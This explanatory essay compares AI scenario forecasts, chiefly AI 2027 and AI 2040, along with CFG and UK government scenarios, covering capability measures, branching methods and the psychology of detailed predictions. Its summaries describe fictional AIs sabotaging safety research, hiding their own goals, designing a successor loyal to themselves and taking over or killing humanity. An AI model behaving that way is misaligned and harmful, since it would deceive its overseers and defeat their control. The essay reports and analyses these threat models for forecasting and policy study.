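# Scenario forecasts of AI progress: comparing fast and slow takeoff on a common capability scale

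## What a scenario forecast is

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a dated story about how artificial intelligence might develop over the next few years. It forecast that by mid-2025 the best AI coding agents, which are programs that work through a job in many steps by themselves, would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified. This test is a set of real problems from software projects that OpenAI picked for reliability (*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*). The best score was actually 74.5% by mid-2025 and 81% by the end of the year, according to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, graded its own forecast. The same report put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Readers can tell that coding scores rose more slowly than forecast and revenue slightly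 faster because the scenario gave numbers with dates.

A scenario forecast is a prediction written as a detailed, dated narrative of one possible future, so that readers can check its claims later. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, an essay from a forecasting blog, argues that a scenario has to obey probability and cause and effect, unlike fiction. It also argues that the details have to fit each other and the present state of the world.

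The foreword to *AI 2027* calls the story a "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Lifland explains that the team set the major elements (when the AIs arrive, whether their goals go wrong, how far governments step in) close to what they thought most likely, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. A fair reader therefore judges the pace and major elements before the details.

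### Probability forecasts, planning scenarios and recommendations

A scenario forecast describes one full path of events, with no spread of probabilities around it. A probability forecast instead gives the chance that something happens by some date, or a median date, by which the forecaster thinks the chance has reached 50%. Such dates make up a forecaster's timeline. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. That median doesn't describe what happens in 2031, or who does it.

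The same people can hold both kinds of forecast with different dates in them, which has confused many readers of *AI 2027*. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, while their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and gives all earlier years together 10%. The forecaster then thinks there is a 70% chance that the event comes after 2027, even though no other year is as likely.

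Forecasters also revise their probabilities. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had moved his median forecast for when an AI could replace an AI company's whole coding staff from late 2029 to mid-2028, but the published scenario did not change. A scenario has to stay fixed to be graded, so it soon stops matching what its authors believe, and readers have to look elsewhere for their current view.

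A planning scenario describes a future to prepare for, whether or not it is likely. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five of them. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AIs outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and some pursue goals their makers never intended. The office does not assess how likely each scenario is. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test their own policies against each future. Sarma and colleagues defend this approach by comparing it to defence planning, in which a ministry prepares for a crisis over Taiwan even if it thinks one is unlikely, because the consequences of being unprepared would be so serious.

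If 2030 looks like "Slow Burn", "Take-Off" will not have been a failed prediction. The set as a whole can be faulted only if it left out the future that happened. But scenarios and forecasts overlap. Calling a future plausible gives it some probability, and the key findings of the British document include the statement that AI capabilities will continue to increase, which is a forecast. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank CFG, also mixes the two. It presents its scenarios as "not predictive", but the team discarded combinations of events that it judged implausible.

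The third neighbour is a recommendation written as a story. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on July 9, has the same dated, step-by-step form as *AI 2027* and comes from the same group. The group describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, until 2040. AI Futures Project's earlier *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains why the group uses a story: many proposals sound good in the abstract but fail once somebody tries to write a plausible sequence of events in which they help. Readers should not grade the year 2040 as a prediction. But *AI 2040* also forecasts that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without this government action.

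These distinctions are older than the debate about AI. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures research, sorts scenarios by the user's question: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Scenario forecasts answer the first question, planning scenarios the second and recommendations the third. The guide notes that Kahn and Wiener, early developers of the scenario method, would not have called a prediction a scenario. Many planners still understand the word that way, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they discuss *AI 2027*.

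### The basic measures of AI progress

*Compute* means computing resources, and training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. By the figures in *AI 2027*, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the fictional company in the story is building datacenters in late 2025 that could train a model with 10²⁸. (The authors call this a thousand times more than GPT-4; division gives five hundred.)

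Algorithmic progress, the other source of better models, covers improved training methods, which yield more capability from the same compute or the same capability from less. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with about half of AI progress at the time they wrote, and growth in compute with the rest.

Effective compute combines the two by adjusting training computation for better algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computation to train this year's model as it did for last year's, and its new methods need only a third as much computation for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. The measure works well when better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. It fits less well when a new method achieves something that the old one could not have achieved with any practical amount of computation. *AI 2027* counts such shifts, like the move from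 game-playing systems to language models, as algorithmic progress too.

None of this measures what an AI can do. For that, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as SWE-bench Verified. Benchmarks suit short-range predictions. *AI 2027* also predicts a score of 65% in mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of basic computer use. OpenAI's agent Operator had reached 38% on this test, and a typical skilled non-expert scores 70%. Benchmarks become less useful over longer periods because no score can pass 100%, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often top out within two years of release. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates the scores.

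The time horizon was meant to remain useful for longer. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. The Government Office for Science cites figures from the evaluation group METR showing that the horizon for software engineering tasks, at a success rate of around 50%, rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months, but the estimate is crude because it uses only two endpoints. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023. It also lists a horizon of roughly 17 hours for April 2026, along with METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are less reliable. This measure therefore also has a practical limit, because someone has to find tasks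 that long and time humans on them.

People often misread time horizons in two ways. First, a 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, and the AI may finish far sooner. Second, the horizon depends on the required success rate. A model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks will reach 80% only on shorter ones, and *AI 2027* used the 80% rate to project the trend forward. The tasks are also mostly software tasks, so a long horizon does not show that the AI could run a sales department for a day.

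Most public arguments are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the least well defined of these terms. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Other definitions are stricter, and the choice can move a forecast by decades. In the survey behind the 2047 median, the researchers' median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Some of that gap reflects the difference between an AI that could do a job and an economy in which AI actually does it. *AI 2027* hardly relies on the term AGI. Its fictional company announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI, but the scenario's own forecasts are based on narrower milestones, such as an AI that matches the best human coder.

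Some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up sharply because AIs can help with AI research. Better AIs can write code for experiments, run them and eventually choose them. If that brings the next model sooner, and the next model helps more, the speedup compounds. *AI 2027* tracks this with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with humans alone. In its scenario the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so a week of research yields what would otherwise have taken a week and a half.

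Whether such a loop speeds up or peters out depends on whether the AIs' help grows faster than the problems get harder. If an improvement would take human researchers 12 months, AIs that double their speed cut that to 6. The next improvement might be harder and require 18 months of human work. If the new AIs make research four times as fast as humans alone, it takes four and a half months, and progress is accelerating. If they make it only 2.5 times as fast, it takes more than seven months, and progress is slowing even though the AIs have improved. Experiments also need compute, which does not grow just because the researchers think faster. Fast and slow scenarios differ mainly in their assumptions about these quantities.

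### The story of *AI 2027*

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research. Its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, and Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. A month later, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which tightens the race between the two countries. The takeoff, meaning the move from one named high level of AI capability to another, takes up the rest of 2027. In March, Agent-3 takes over coding, with 200,000 copies running in parallel. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The company's safety researchers then find signs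 that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work and has goals of its own. A whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and a joint committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to carry on. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to share Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027. By 2030 the AIs are running nearly everything, and that year they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon, as Lifland recounts on AXRP. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI. It has only a few months to test the result, but the method happens to work, and humans stay in control.

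*AI 2027* recommends neither of its endings as a plan, though its authors think slowing down is the better choice. In the story, AIs that can mostly do a research engineer's job give way during 2027 to AIs that surpass all humans at all tasks. The authors wrote that this progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, so one year in the story could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years in reality.

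A common capability scale describes different scenarios using the same measures: the tier of work AIs can take over, the number of copies running, how fast they work, and the progress multiplier. Readers can then tell whether two authors disagree about what AIs will be able to do, or only about when and how quickly they will get there. Later readers can also compare real AI systems with the fictional ones and estimate which path, if any, the world is following.

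## How branching timelines are built

AI scenario writers mostly work in one of two ways. Some start from the present and write forward, period by period, until they reach an ending. Others list open questions about the future, combine the possible answers, and write a story for each combination that seems worth keeping. Unless readers know which method the writers used, they can't tell whether a future is missing because the writers found it unlikely or because they wanted a short list.

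### Writing forward from the present

Lifland recounts on AXRP that he wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the one up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. Redrafting addresses a weakness of writing in chronological order. The events they write for 2026 limit what can happen in 2027, but they discover which early details were mistakes only when they try to write the later ones.

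For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. It describes its forecast as much less certain from 2027 on, because the AIs in the scenario have begun to speed up the research that produces better AIs. By October 2027, the scenario relies on guesses about the strategy of AIs that outperform the best humans in most domains, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

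Lifland explains that writing a scenario forward by always choosing the most likely next event makes a bad forecast, because it includes too few extreme events. Suppose that some extreme event has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that it doesn't happen, but the chance of at least one such event in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three. The team had no formal rule for correcting this. Lifland now thinks they probably should have included more extreme events, although each one would have given critics an easy target.

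*AI 2027* also draws on comments from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a developing situation. (AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives different counts, with "more than a dozen" exercises informing the scenario, over 30 run in total, and hundreds of reviewers.) An exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. It starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this date because it is the last point at which the story feels to them anything like a robust prediction. After it, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

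Most of these games end with superintelligence. All of them have included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have included a world war. The games are good for finding moves the authors overlooked, but they are poor evidence of how often these events would happen in reality, because every group starts after the superhuman coder has been built and the theft has taken place.

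Five research supplements accompany the story, on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that these supplements turn a cool story into a serious contribution to the debate. On AXRP, Lifland describes a more modest role for them. He says the compute forecast was ready early and went more or less straight into the story. For the AIs' goals, the team wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they found most likely. But the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the main events to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as slow, would have meant rewriting much of the text. The takeoff work influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise these two supplements mainly explain the team's reasoning.

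The year in the title, 2027, was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, not the output of a model. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the group's later scenario, reports that by the time they finished, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still their modal year and partly, it seems, because changing it would have been so laborious. Most of the probabilities are in the supplements, which include independent estimates from the forecasting group FutureSearch.

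AI 2027 has two endings that branch from October 2027. The team wrote the "race" ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the branch point and wrote the "slowdown" ending, asking what would most likely keep humans in control. Lifland says they added it mainly because they wanted to see what success would require and worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They tried to write a good ending that would hold up even if making the AIs safe took longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find a believable course of international politics that allowed for this. They settled for a story in which a few months are enough. Their failure is some evidence that few plausible paths lead to a good ending, although a different team might have found one that allowed more time.

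### Starting from uncertainties

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in July 2025, each with two endings. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts them by whether AI-automated research makes progress fast or progress stays gradual, and by whether a single dominant actor leads development or several compete. These two variables give only four combinations, so the five scenarios must have come from a longer process that this grid simplifies.

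The team began with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and kept nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous the AIs are. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a definition. The answer for "Automated AI R&D" is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. An international safety agreement counts only if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China.

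Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers, too many to judge one by one. The Centre for Future Generations therefore looked at pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would be unlikely to make AI a national security priority unless AI was accelerating its own development. Each rule matters, because forbidding one combination of two answers removes a quarter of the 512 futures. This rule is open to doubt, since states have raced to build many weapons that could not improve themselves.

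The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exist without large-scale misuse. It says it excluded this outcome "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set of scenarios had to stay small. The number of published scenarios that go badly therefore reflects what policymakers need to prepare for more than how likely a bad outcome is.

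From what remained, the team formed about ten narratives and drafted them year by year. Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts between September 2024 and April 2025. The team excluded people with direct ties to the AI industry. In the arms race scenario, the team had assumed that rivalry would lead to acute conflict. After hearing from experts who expected a long standoff, it wrote an ending for each outcome. The team considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each future and the decisions leading to it seriously.

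Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts, and the CFG team used *AI 2027*'s compute projections as a benchmark for the upper limit of its own. Because the two projects are not independent, their agreement that a fast takeoff is plausible should count for less than agreement between independent projects. The CFG team wrote its scenarios first and then gave each one a growth rate for the largest training run, starting at 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold in "Take-off". These rates make the scenarios easier to compare, but they are not evidence for the scenarios because they were chosen to fit them.

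The British Government Office for Science used a similar method with fewer questions. In 2023, working with over 70 experts, it chose five uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It tested every outcome against every other and cut the list to 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Such a vote favours contrast, so it can easily select an unlikely but distinctive future and leave out a likely one that resembles another choice.

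For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the scenarios using new research, expert workshops and peer review. It now scores each one from 1 to 5 on six axes: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Labour displacement was part of adoption until the office, after comments from peer reviewers, separated how widely people use AI from what it does to their jobs. The scores are relative to what is plausible by 2030, so even a 1 on capability means AIs substantially better than those of 2026. The six scales allow 15,625 combinations of scores. The office wrote scenarios for five of them and gives no likelihoods for those five.

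In 2026, the OECD also published a set of four trajectories to 2030, ranging from stalling to accelerating progress. Ordering futures by pace makes them easy to grasp, but pace determines only part of the outcome. In the British set, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 on capability, but "Slow Burn" scores 4 on security and 3 on distribution, while "Open Frontier" scores 2 and 5. In "Open Frontier", many companies and countries have AIs close to the best available, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

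### Branches on choices and branches on facts

A branch point is a moment in a scenario after which the story continues in two or more versions. To be comparable, the branches must share everything before that moment and begin with different outcomes of the same event, such as a vote or a training run. Once readers learn how the real event turned out, they know which branch to keep following. Several of the CFG scenarios work this way, sharing an opening until what the team calls a "distinctive event". The British scenarios have no such branch points. Each describes the world in 2030, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another.

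The outcome at a branch point can depend on a human choice or a technical fact. In a choice branch, somebody in the story could have brought about the other outcome by deciding differently at that moment, with the technology unchanged. In a fact branch, the outcome depends on how the technology works, and the people in the story can only find out.

CFG's "Plateau" contains a clear fact branch. In early 2027, after two years of disappointing progress, a fictional company called FrontierAI starts one last, enormous training run, with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In one ending, the new agent is only modestly better, AI stocks crash, and society gets several calm years to adapt to the AIs it already has. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and by the end of 2027 people have stripped out its safeguards and hackers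 are using it at scale. FrontierAI's managers make the same decision in both endings, and the outcome depends on whether more compute produces a reliable agent, which they can't control.

*AI 2027* branches at a committee's decision in October 2027 about whether to keep using an AI called Agent-4. The safety researchers want the company to stop using it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. The branches start with the same AI, evidence and Chinese rival, and differ at first only in what the committee decides.

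The "race" and "slowdown" endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to October 2027, by which time AIs have already taken over coding and most of AI research. The slowdown delays progress by a few months, so the two endings are not a fast and a slow forecast of the technology. Someone who expects slow progress will disagree with the story well before the endings split, and will find both far too fast. *AI 2027* allows for progress up to five times slower or faster only in a note, and has no branch for it. A slow branch would have to split off by early 2027 and depend on a fact, such as whether AIs that can write code turn out to be much use for the rest of research.

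Comparing the two endings doesn't isolate the effect of the vote either. The slowdown ending depends on both the vote and the safer method succeeding within a few months, which the committee doesn't control. To see what the vote alone achieves, a reader would need a third ending in which the committee slows down but a few months aren't enough. The authors struggled with a similar problem when they tried to write a more robust slowdown. Without such an ending, readers could easily conclude that a short pause is enough, which the authors don't believe.

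Some cases are harder to classify. In both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows after 2028. In "Slow Burn" the causes are a shortage of compute, the limits of current AI designs and a lack of good data for specialised work. In "Open Frontier" a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains, so companies can't get enough compute. The two scenarios get the same capability score, but the slowdown in "Open Frontier" results from human decisions, and progress might pick up again if the conflict ended. A reader therefore can't tell from a low score in 2030 whether the technology has hit a limit. The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* is also hard to classify, because Chinese leaders choose to attempt it but its success depends on the company's security and some luck.

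The distinction also affects what a probability means. A forecast about a government's decision can change that decision, whereas reading that FrontierAI's training run has a 40% chance of success doesn't change the chance. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, say that US Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*. If officials slow down because a scenario frightened them, its prediction of a race will have failed, even though the forecasters may have been right about where things were heading. The result of a training run would show whether they had understood the technology.

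### The branches of *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, has one main branch point, in 2029, when the American government chooses how to respond to the race towards superintelligence. The branches share a history in which AIs disrupt the labour market and AI becomes the biggest issue of the 2028 election. Without intervention, the companies would fully automate AI research in 2030. Hamamoto explains that when the project began, lead author Thomas Larsen put roughly even odds on progress being at least that fast. Kokotajlo's estimate had the same role in *AI 2027*. The group wanted its scenarios to cover different parts of its uncertainty, so *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* together come closer to a fast and a slower forecast than the two endings of *AI 2027* do.

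The story splits into five plans from 2029. The authors recommend Plan A and describe it at length, and they sketch the others in an appendix. A supplement by Lifland compares the plans and treats C+, a variant of Plan C, separately. The table gives his median estimates, assuming the government or companies attempt each plan from early 2029. Takeoff here runs from an AI that automates coding to one capable of taking control from humans. The last column gives the range of probabilities that five of the authors assign to each plan actually happening.

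| Plan | What happens from 2029 | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Odds of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and AI research becomes public | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows American companies | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
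| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | A global halt to more capable AI | no estimate | no estimate | no separate estimate |

The length of takeoff varies sixfold in this table, although the technology is the same in every row. Lifland predicts that governments will hold AI research back under Plan A, not that the research will be harder. So when a scenario contains a slow takeoff, readers have to check whether progress is slow by itself or because somebody in the story slows it down.

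The last two columns are easy to confuse. The 72% chance of avoiding a takeover applies only if the world attempts Plan A, which the authors think is unlikely. Multiplying it by the 3% to 15% odds of Plan A gives a roughly 2% to 11% chance that the world both follows the plan and avoids a takeover. Rodriguez and Cox report higher odds, 5% to 20%, for "Plan A (or something like it)", possibly because more futures fit this looser wording.

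The detailed account of Plan D runs from an AI that automates coding in early 2030 to superintelligence in early 2031 (the group's announcement has superintelligence in 2030), then refers readers to the "race" ending that the group had already written for *AI 2027*. Plan C leads to the "slowdown" ending in the same way. The two endings from 2025 have thus become branches of a larger tree. Plan A describes how the world could get years instead of months to make AI safe, which the team could not work out the first time.

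In *AI 2027*, every government does what the authors think it probably would. In Plan A, as Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), America makes only good choices, while all other countries behave believably and try to thwart America when they have reason to. After 2029, Plan A follows a single timeline through further decisions: countries restart AI research under shared rules in 2030, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and move on towards superintelligence in 2040. At each decision, the authors write the option they recommend. They still predict what follows from it, such as China's response or the growth of the economy, and readers can judge them on those predictions.

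All of these branches are choices, so the tree doesn't show where the authors disagree about facts. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan C at about 70%, while their co-author Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Since the plan is the same, they presumably disagree about how hard it is to make AIs safe in a few months. The authors also have some sympathy for a halt, and say that the choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on how long a deal between the United States and China would last and how difficult the safety problem is. A tree that branched on the difficulty of the safety problem would show which plans still work if it is hard.

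The story also has no branch in which the technology arrives early. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. If he is right, the president in the story makes the choice after the companies have automated their research.

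## Whether detail makes a forecast less likely

A scenario writer has to choose the year of a breakthrough, the thief who steals the model and even the kind of contract a company signs with the Pentagon, and any of these choices can turn out wrong. Many critics therefore think that a long, specific story about the future deserves less belief than a short, vague one. The objection goes like this:

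- Each added detail can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true, or at best leave it unchanged.
- Detail makes a story feel more likely.
- So readers of detailed scenarios believe them more than they should.

The claim about probability is a theorem, and psychologists have good experimental evidence for the claim about feelings. The conclusion doesn't quite follow from these two claims, because a vivid story could bring a reader who greatly underestimates an event's probability closer to the truth.

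### How the probabilities multiply

The probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability that A happens, because every future that contains both also contains A. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The probability of a longer story is the chance of its first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, all ten happen with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, the probability is about 1%.

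Some people multiply the chance that each step has on its own, rather than its chance given the steps before it, which is only correct if the steps are independent. If each of ten steps has a 60% chance on its own, multiplying gives 0.6%. But suppose the steps all depend on whether AIs turn out to be very useful for AI research. There is a 60% chance that they do, in which case each step has a 95% chance, and a 40% chance that they don't, in which case each has a 7.5% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now about 0.6 × 0.95¹⁰, or 36%, which is sixty times higher. The steps of *AI 2027* are correlated in this way, since an AI that can take over coding makes faster research more likely, and faster research makes a better AI more likely. This correlation is a good reply to a critic who multiplies stand-alone chances, but not to the 11% figure, which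 already takes it into account.

The story's ending is also at least as likely as the whole story, because other routes can lead to it. Suppose the ten-step story has an 11% chance of happening in full, and that if any step fails, there is a 30% chance of reaching the same ending by another route. The ending then has about a 38% chance.

Many details in *AI 2027* have little effect on the ending. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that its team is "not at all confident" it picked the most likely way for the Defense Department to finance its work with OpenBrain, and that it chose a specific contract to be concrete. If the department chose another kind of contract, the rest of the story could stay the same. The AIs' goals are a more important example. In the story, the AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power. Lifland told Filan, the host of AXRP,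 that the team gave this particular outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Multiplying a story's 11% probability by 15% would bring it below 2%, but AIs with different unwanted goals might also take over.

### How detail affects judgment

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, although both can't be more likely than one alone. In a similar test with 245 students, the average was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that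 drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause happens than how likely both are together. If Russia invaded Poland, a diplomatic break would be fairly likely, and that higher probability raises people's estimate of the chance that both happen.

No forecaster in Istanbul saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The people who read about Poland learned of a path to a diplomatic break that the others might not have considered, so the other group's 0.14% may have been too low. Similarly, someone who had never thought about AIs automating AI research before reading *AI 2027* could have started with too low an estimate.

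Other experiments rule out this excuse by showing people both options. Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 students a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option. In a test with an actual forecast, in October 1980, 93 people ranked how likely various results were for the tennis champion Björn Borg if he reached the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. The added detail fitted their picture of Borg as a winner, so it made the forecast more believable even though the forecast now covered fewer possible outcomes.

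Asking for counts instead of percentages can prevent many of these errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. A reader of *AI 2027* can likewise imagine 100 futures that start from today, then count how many contain superintelligence by the end of 2027 and how many contain the whole story. The second count can't be higher, because every future that contains the whole story also contains superintelligence by that date.

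The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related error in people who imagine several futures. He had political experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy (*Expert Political Judgment*, as recounted by the economics blog Econlib, 2006). Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The exercise also led experts to raise their probabilities for events that never happened, which made their forecasts less accurate.

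Dividing each probability by the total makes them add up to 100%, so a 30% chance becomes 19%. But someone who reads only one scenario and concludes it has a 30% chance has no total to check, and may never notice the problem.

The worst affected were experts on the topic who were "foxes", Tetlock's term for open-minded forecasters who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually predict better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but in this exercise the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found the same habit in judgments about the past, where experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone another way. This resistance is a poor model for readers of AI scenarios, because it would also lead them to reject good arguments.

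Scenario authors are more exposed to this effect than their readers, because they are specialists who spend months imagining one future in detail. The evidence on the *AI 2027* team is mixed. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier between the start of writing and publication, from 2038 to 2031, while Kokotajlo's moved later, from 2027 to 2028. Lifland attributes his change mostly to early versions of the team's timelines models and to better benchmark scores than he expected. But he thinks one of his shifts came at least partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

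*AI 2027* was also meant to affect readers. Lifland told Filan that one reason to write a scenario is that it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees this as the main problem. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he argues that *AI 2027* relies on narrative techniques rather than forecasting. He points to the opening page, with its graphs, its list of credentials and its inciting incident, and complains that it asserts without argument that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution. The research supplements answer part of this criticism, since they contain much of the team's reasoning, but someone who reads only the story will see few of the probabilities.

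### What the detail is for

Lifland says the aim is to make the story as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On this view, a scenario is like one sample from a distribution of futures. The actual future will include many details that nobody would have thought likely, so a story without such details would be unrealistic.

A detailed story of fast AI progress is unlikely to come true in full, but that doesn't favour slow progress over fast. Each added detail also lowers the probability of a slow story, such as one in which AI stalls in 2028 for three named reasons, after two named companies go bankrupt. To compare a fast future with a slow one, readers have to describe both at the same level of detail.

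A reader can't infer much about the distribution from one sample, though. *AI 2027* alone doesn't show whether the team thought superintelligence by the end of 2027 had a 10% or a 60% chance. The story also isn't a random sample, because the team set the major elements close to what it thought most likely.

Another reply, which Tversky and Kahneman make themselves, is that a vague forecast is safe but not very useful. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. They accept scenarios as a way to stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

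Detail also makes disagreement more precise. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* comments only on the parts of the story that seemed wrong and calls everything else "either fine or excellent". Its first core disagreement is with the claim that AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. It calls this plausible but too fast, and says the scenario gives too little detail to justify the figure. If *AI 2027* had said only that AI would transform the world within a decade, the critic could have disagreed without either side learning that they differed about how much AI was speeding up research in a particular year.

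Specific steps can also serve as warning signs. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on observable developments that would make them reconsider their plans. One of their examples is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research, which would undermine the assumptions behind slower scenarios. Officials can use such a trigger without believing every part of a scenario that includes it.

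### Why the title says 2027

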